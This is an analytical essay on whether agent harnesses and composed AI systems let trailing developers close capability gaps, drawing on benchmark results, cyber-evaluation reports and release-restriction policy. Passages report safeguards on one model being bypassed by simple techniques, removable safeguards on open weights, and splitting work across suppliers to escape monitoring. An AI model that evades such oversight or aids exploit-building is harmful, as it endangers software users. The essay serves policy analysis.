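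The second test was NetHack, a dungeon game in which a character's death ends the attempt. Each agent played the same dungeon five times and could consult the record of its earlier attempts. The scores below are averages of the best result in five attempts. They range from 0 to 100 and estimate how often human players who get that far go on to win.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
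|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5 | 24.5 |

Kimi K3 with the record did not quite match GPT-5.6 without it. Both models roughly doubled their scores, so the gap between them grew from 8.4 points to 13.2, although the ratio fell slightly. The models also used different basic harnesses, so comparing them is less exact than comparing scores within each row.

GPT-5.5 gained more from the record when it had tools for working with it. When it could only read the record, it scored 23.1% on ARC-AGI-3, about the same as without the record but with all its other tools. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. A model that programs badly would probably gain less from the same record.

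Weaker models can still catch up when a test has a ceiling. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a harness maker's account of its own product, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when given a similar record and programming tools. The same model had scored 30.16% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Opus 5 in the Strands harness beat GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness by 37 points, but Strands Agents used the 25 public games and gave Opus 5 tools that GPT-6 Astra did not have in ARC Prize's main test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, so the lead disappears when both models have a good harness. Both scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark cannot show which model would do better on harder games.

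Adding memory or more agents does not by itself guarantee a large gain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results from outside harnesses on the public games, includes a system with memory and code execution that scored 5.2%. A team of six agents with fixed roles scored 38.1% for $18,000, while another entry scored 63.1% for $4,788. The entries may use different models, so the scores cannot be used to rank the structures.

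### Training a model with its harness

Developers can build part of a structure into the model by training the model within that structure. The model attempts many tasks using the harness's tools and memory, and an automatic check scores the results. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the more successful sequences of actions more likely. If runs that include a plan and a test of the result succeed more often, the model learns to plan and test without a designer having to code those steps. It can also learn when to give part of a task to a copy of itself.

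OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and long histories summarised, and that its products work the same way. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness therefore removed something that GPT-5.6 Sol was trained to rely on. This may explain part of its low score, and it means that testing such a model "alone" is not a neutral condition.

A single model can also learn from a team's outputs. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes a cycle in which several models work together, each learns from the team's outputs, and the improved models form a new team. The new teams did 14.9% better on average than the original ones. The individual models also kept some of the benefit of working together when run alone, which takes only one model's compute.

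This kind of training may be one reason that some structures help strong models less. Microsoft's diagnostic panel generally improved accuracy more for weaker models, and a model that has already learned to check its first diagnosis benefits less from a separate agent that does so. This reasoning does not apply to a searchable record of past work, which holds information that the model's parameters do not. OpenAI has added a similar feature to its coding product, Codex, which lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session.

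Training also blurs the distinction between composed systems and single models. Suppose a designer writes code that sends every bug to a planner, a programmer and a tester. A later model does all three jobs itself and starts copies of itself when it needs to search several files at once. It is still a composed system while the copies run, but the plan for combining them comes from the model's parameters instead of the designer's code. The designer of the first system can replace the tester with a better model from another supplier, while changing how the later model tests its work may require more training.

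A comparison can still be fair if each model gets the best structure available to it, at a similar cost. But the structures may then differ, so the result measures the model and harness together. For this reason, ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, acknowledged in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

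## What the answer implies for gaps between AI developers

The simplest argument is that a developer without the best model can catch up by building a better system from weaker parts. MDASH's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym seems to support this, as does the claim by AISLE's founder that the advantage in security comes from the system around the model.

The leading developer can use composition too. Suppose a follower is G points behind the leader on some scale of ability, and composition adds F points to the follower's score and L points to the leader's. The remaining gap is G − (F − L), so composition narrows it only by the difference between the two gains.

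### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap equals about six months of progress. The table shows how that gap changes if composition adds 5 points to the follower's score. The gains are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

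| Added to the leader | Remaining gap | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2 points | 1.7 months |
| 2 points | 4 points | 3.4 months |
| 5 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| 8 points | 10 points | 8.6 months |

If only the follower uses a composed system, the gap looks like less than two months. If the leader also gains 2 points from its own composed system, the gap is about three and a half months. The saturation threshold reported by Kim and colleagues suggests that a leader gains less from extra agents on tasks it already does well. It may gain more on harder tasks, which would leave the follower further behind.

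A one-off gain also doesn't make the follower improve faster afterwards. A 3-point advantage from composition saves the follower about two and a half months. If both developers then improve by 14 points a year, the remaining 4-point gap doesn't shrink.

How many months a score gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 157.3, which was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is 4.4 months. Counting from when a frontier model first passed 157.3 gives the same result, since GPT-5.4 Pro did so in early March. But each score has a 90% confidence interval about 5 or 6 points wide, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

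The two methods sometimes give different results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in the first months of 2026 and counted this as a four-month lag, although 8 points at the usual pace would be almost seven months. This is probably partly because the frontier was moving unusually fast, at about 18 points a year between December and April. It has since sped up further. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, 11.5 points above Fable 5 in June. At that pace, 7 points is only about three months. A developer can therefore fall further behind in points while staying the same number of months behind.

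### Current measurements

Some estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models, whose parameters are private, focus on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's security index to assess the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported an estimate from Lyptus Research, which measures how long a hacking task a model can complete. The most recent result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

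| Source | Comparison | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, security | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open-weight and closed models, security | 5.7 months |
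| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, security | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, simulated attacks | 4 to 5 months |

AISI's July estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Small differences in reliability may compound over a long attack, which would explain the larger gap, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

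The token budget can matter more than any of these gaps. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million, as The Decoder reported. The length of the longest task that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. A follower that uses five times as many tokens as the leader could therefore appear to overtake it, until the leader raises its own budget.

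### When the index and the task disagree

A broad index averages many abilities, so two models with the same score can differ greatly on one task. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that GLM-5.2 had roughly the general ability of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but the security skills of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Kimi K3, by contrast, compared better with leading US models on its developer's published benchmarks than in a security test. Of the 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot AI published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But in a joint British and American security test a week after its release, it scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test included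 turning known flaws into working exploits (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*), the stage of security work where the best closed models have had their clearest lead.

The measured gap also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the questions may have leaked into the training data.

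### Improving a model without retraining it

The best argument that followers can gain a lot from composition is its low cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including tools, better prompts, agent harnesses and verifiers. To compare them, it defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training computation would have to increase to reach the same score without the technique.

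| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agents that plan and search for solutions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

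On school mathematics problems, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

The leader can use these techniques too. Say the leader trained its model with ten times as much computation as the follower, and the follower adds a technique that improves performance as much as 20 times more training computation would. The follower then matches a model without the technique that was trained with twice the leader's computation. Once the leader adds a technique worth the same factor, its tenfold advantage returns. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more. For example, step-by-step reasoning helped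 larger models most, and small models struggled to learn to use tools.

The individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little on the benchmark used. One calculation for mathematics gave a factor of more than a million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high and expected diminishing returns from combining techniques. Since 2023, developers have trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a follower that starts with one of these models already has that gain.

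### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Followers also benefit as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, hardware (fₕ) turns the money into computation, and algorithms (fₐ) turn the computation into performance, so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time.

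In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, but by 2021 it cost about $5. The computation available per dollar had been doubling about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy had been halving every nine months. Over four years, these trends together would cut the cost by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to about $6.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the same investment, including the one that invests most. If an ability appears at a certain level of performance, the largest investor reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By the time the individual has it, the largest investor has moved on to abilities that nobody else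 has.

This result changes when performance on a task has a ceiling. Handwritten-digit classifiers have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up. But in a direct contest such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

Later evidence supports both effects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Yet according to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that the US has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%. A leader with more computing power can run more agents and repeated attempts in a composed system.

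### Four kinds of follower

How much composition helps a trailing developer depends on which components it can use. A company that can buy access to a frontier model has the easiest route, because it can combine the leader's model with its own components. Microsoft did this with MDASH, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the hardest cases.

Such a company depends on its rival. OpenAI could raise its price, refuse some security requests or keep its best model for itself, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Microsoft's July results don't show how well MDASH would perform without GPT-5.4. Suppose MDASH used GPT-5.4 to solve a tenth of CyberGym's tasks and could solve only half of those without it. Its score would then fall by 5 points, enough to erase its lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber on the stricter measure.

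Suleyman (2026) writes in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that a business must assume any model it depends on could disappear, so every model in a system should be replaceable. MDASH's design makes replacement easier, but it doesn't guarantee that another supplier has an equally good model to sell.

A developer limited to open-weight models does not depend on another company for continued access, because nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. It can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. But it starts from a model several months behind the frontier, and the leading developer can use the same open-weight models in its own systems. To close the gap, it has to build a better harness than the leader's or work on tasks where the leader's harness adds little.

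A follower with private data, such as a hospital with patient records, can be ahead on its own task while well behind on a general index, as long as it keeps the data from the leader. Microsoft is another such follower. The Decoder reports that the company claims to receive more than 100 trillion security signals a day from its products.

A follower with little computing power gains least from techniques that make each answer 80 or 200 times as expensive. It can still achieve a lot by choosing its targets, because some open-weight models are very cheap. At the prices AISI used, a simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and running it 70 times doesn't help if it fails at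 the same step every time.

### Whether restricting a model buys time

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, in an effort called Project Glasswing, to let defenders repair software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic concluded that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

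This is good evidence that restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months, in line with the measured gaps. But Anthropic was judging its own policy and a competitor's model, and Barry's estimate suggests the head start may have been longer. If he counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the frontier as of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Sceptics reply that attackers already had models that were nearly as good. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* supports this for most security work, where the publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as capable and cheaper, but finds a large difference in exploitation. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that took full control for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. No known pipeline of weaker models had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits either, so restricting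 it probably delayed that work much more than the discovery of flaws.

A head start helps defenders only if they deliver repairs before attackers catch up. Suppose attackers would normally get a comparable model after six months, but a good harness lets them do the same work after four. If defenders need three months to repair a flaw and deliver the update, they have one month to find it. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, so finding more flaws earlier helps most when updates reach users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

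Restricting models to a chosen group hurts defenders outside it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same defences can stop many more attacks. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Some open-weight developers also see a case for delay. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work.

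### Whether to test models or whole systems

Rules are much easier to enforce on individual models than on composed systems, which anyone can build and then change the next day. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government can identify them and require tests before release. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest investors in computation can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because dangerous abilities will probably appear in their models first.

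Testing a model alone can miss what it will do in use, because components together can do things that none would do alone. Even for a single model, the result depends on the test conditions. If a rule applied to any model that could complete an eight-hour hacking task, GPT-5.3 Codex would fall below the threshold with two million tokens and above it with ten million.

Davidson and colleagues similarly conclude that rules based on training computation would not account for cheap improvements made later. They recommend testing a model with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound, because better techniques may follow. A developer could also leave a safety buffer. If an ability became dangerous at 160 points on some scale, and later improvements could add 5, the developer would apply its protections at 155. A larger buffer covers more unexpected improvements but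 restricts more models that would never have become dangerous.

The developer of a closed model can monitor how it is used after release. If a customer builds a dangerous system around the model, the developer may notice from the requests and block them, unless the customer divides the work among several suppliers. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on a private computer, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the security risks of frontier models covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web.

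A practical way to divide the testing would be to test each frontier model in a strong harness with a generous budget, and each composed system when its owner deploys it for risky work. The model's developer would be responsible for what a competent user could make the model do, and the system's owner would be responsible for the tools, data and permissions it added. This would still miss systems built by criminals, who won't submit them for testing.

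### How long a lead lasts

A developer can lose its exclusive hold on an ability within months but remain ahead overall. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* quotes the AI policy analyst Dean Ball's prediction that other countries would have models like Mythos Preview "within a year or two". On simulated attacks, it took about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, matched Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, on three networks with stronger defences than AISI had used before. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

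For a hospital that runs old software, the important date is when any attacker can carry out a given attack, regardless of who has the best model by then. A composed system can bring that date forward even if the leading developer gains equally from composition and the gap between developers stays the same. The gap matters more to governments and companies that compete with one another.

The value of a lead also depends on whether the stronger model can protect people from the weaker ones. It often can in software, because a defender that finds a flaw first can fix it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may be different, since even a very capable model might not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent someone designed with a weaker one. There, a six-month lead gives governments time to restrict access to the dangerous ability, but may not be long enough to develop a defence.
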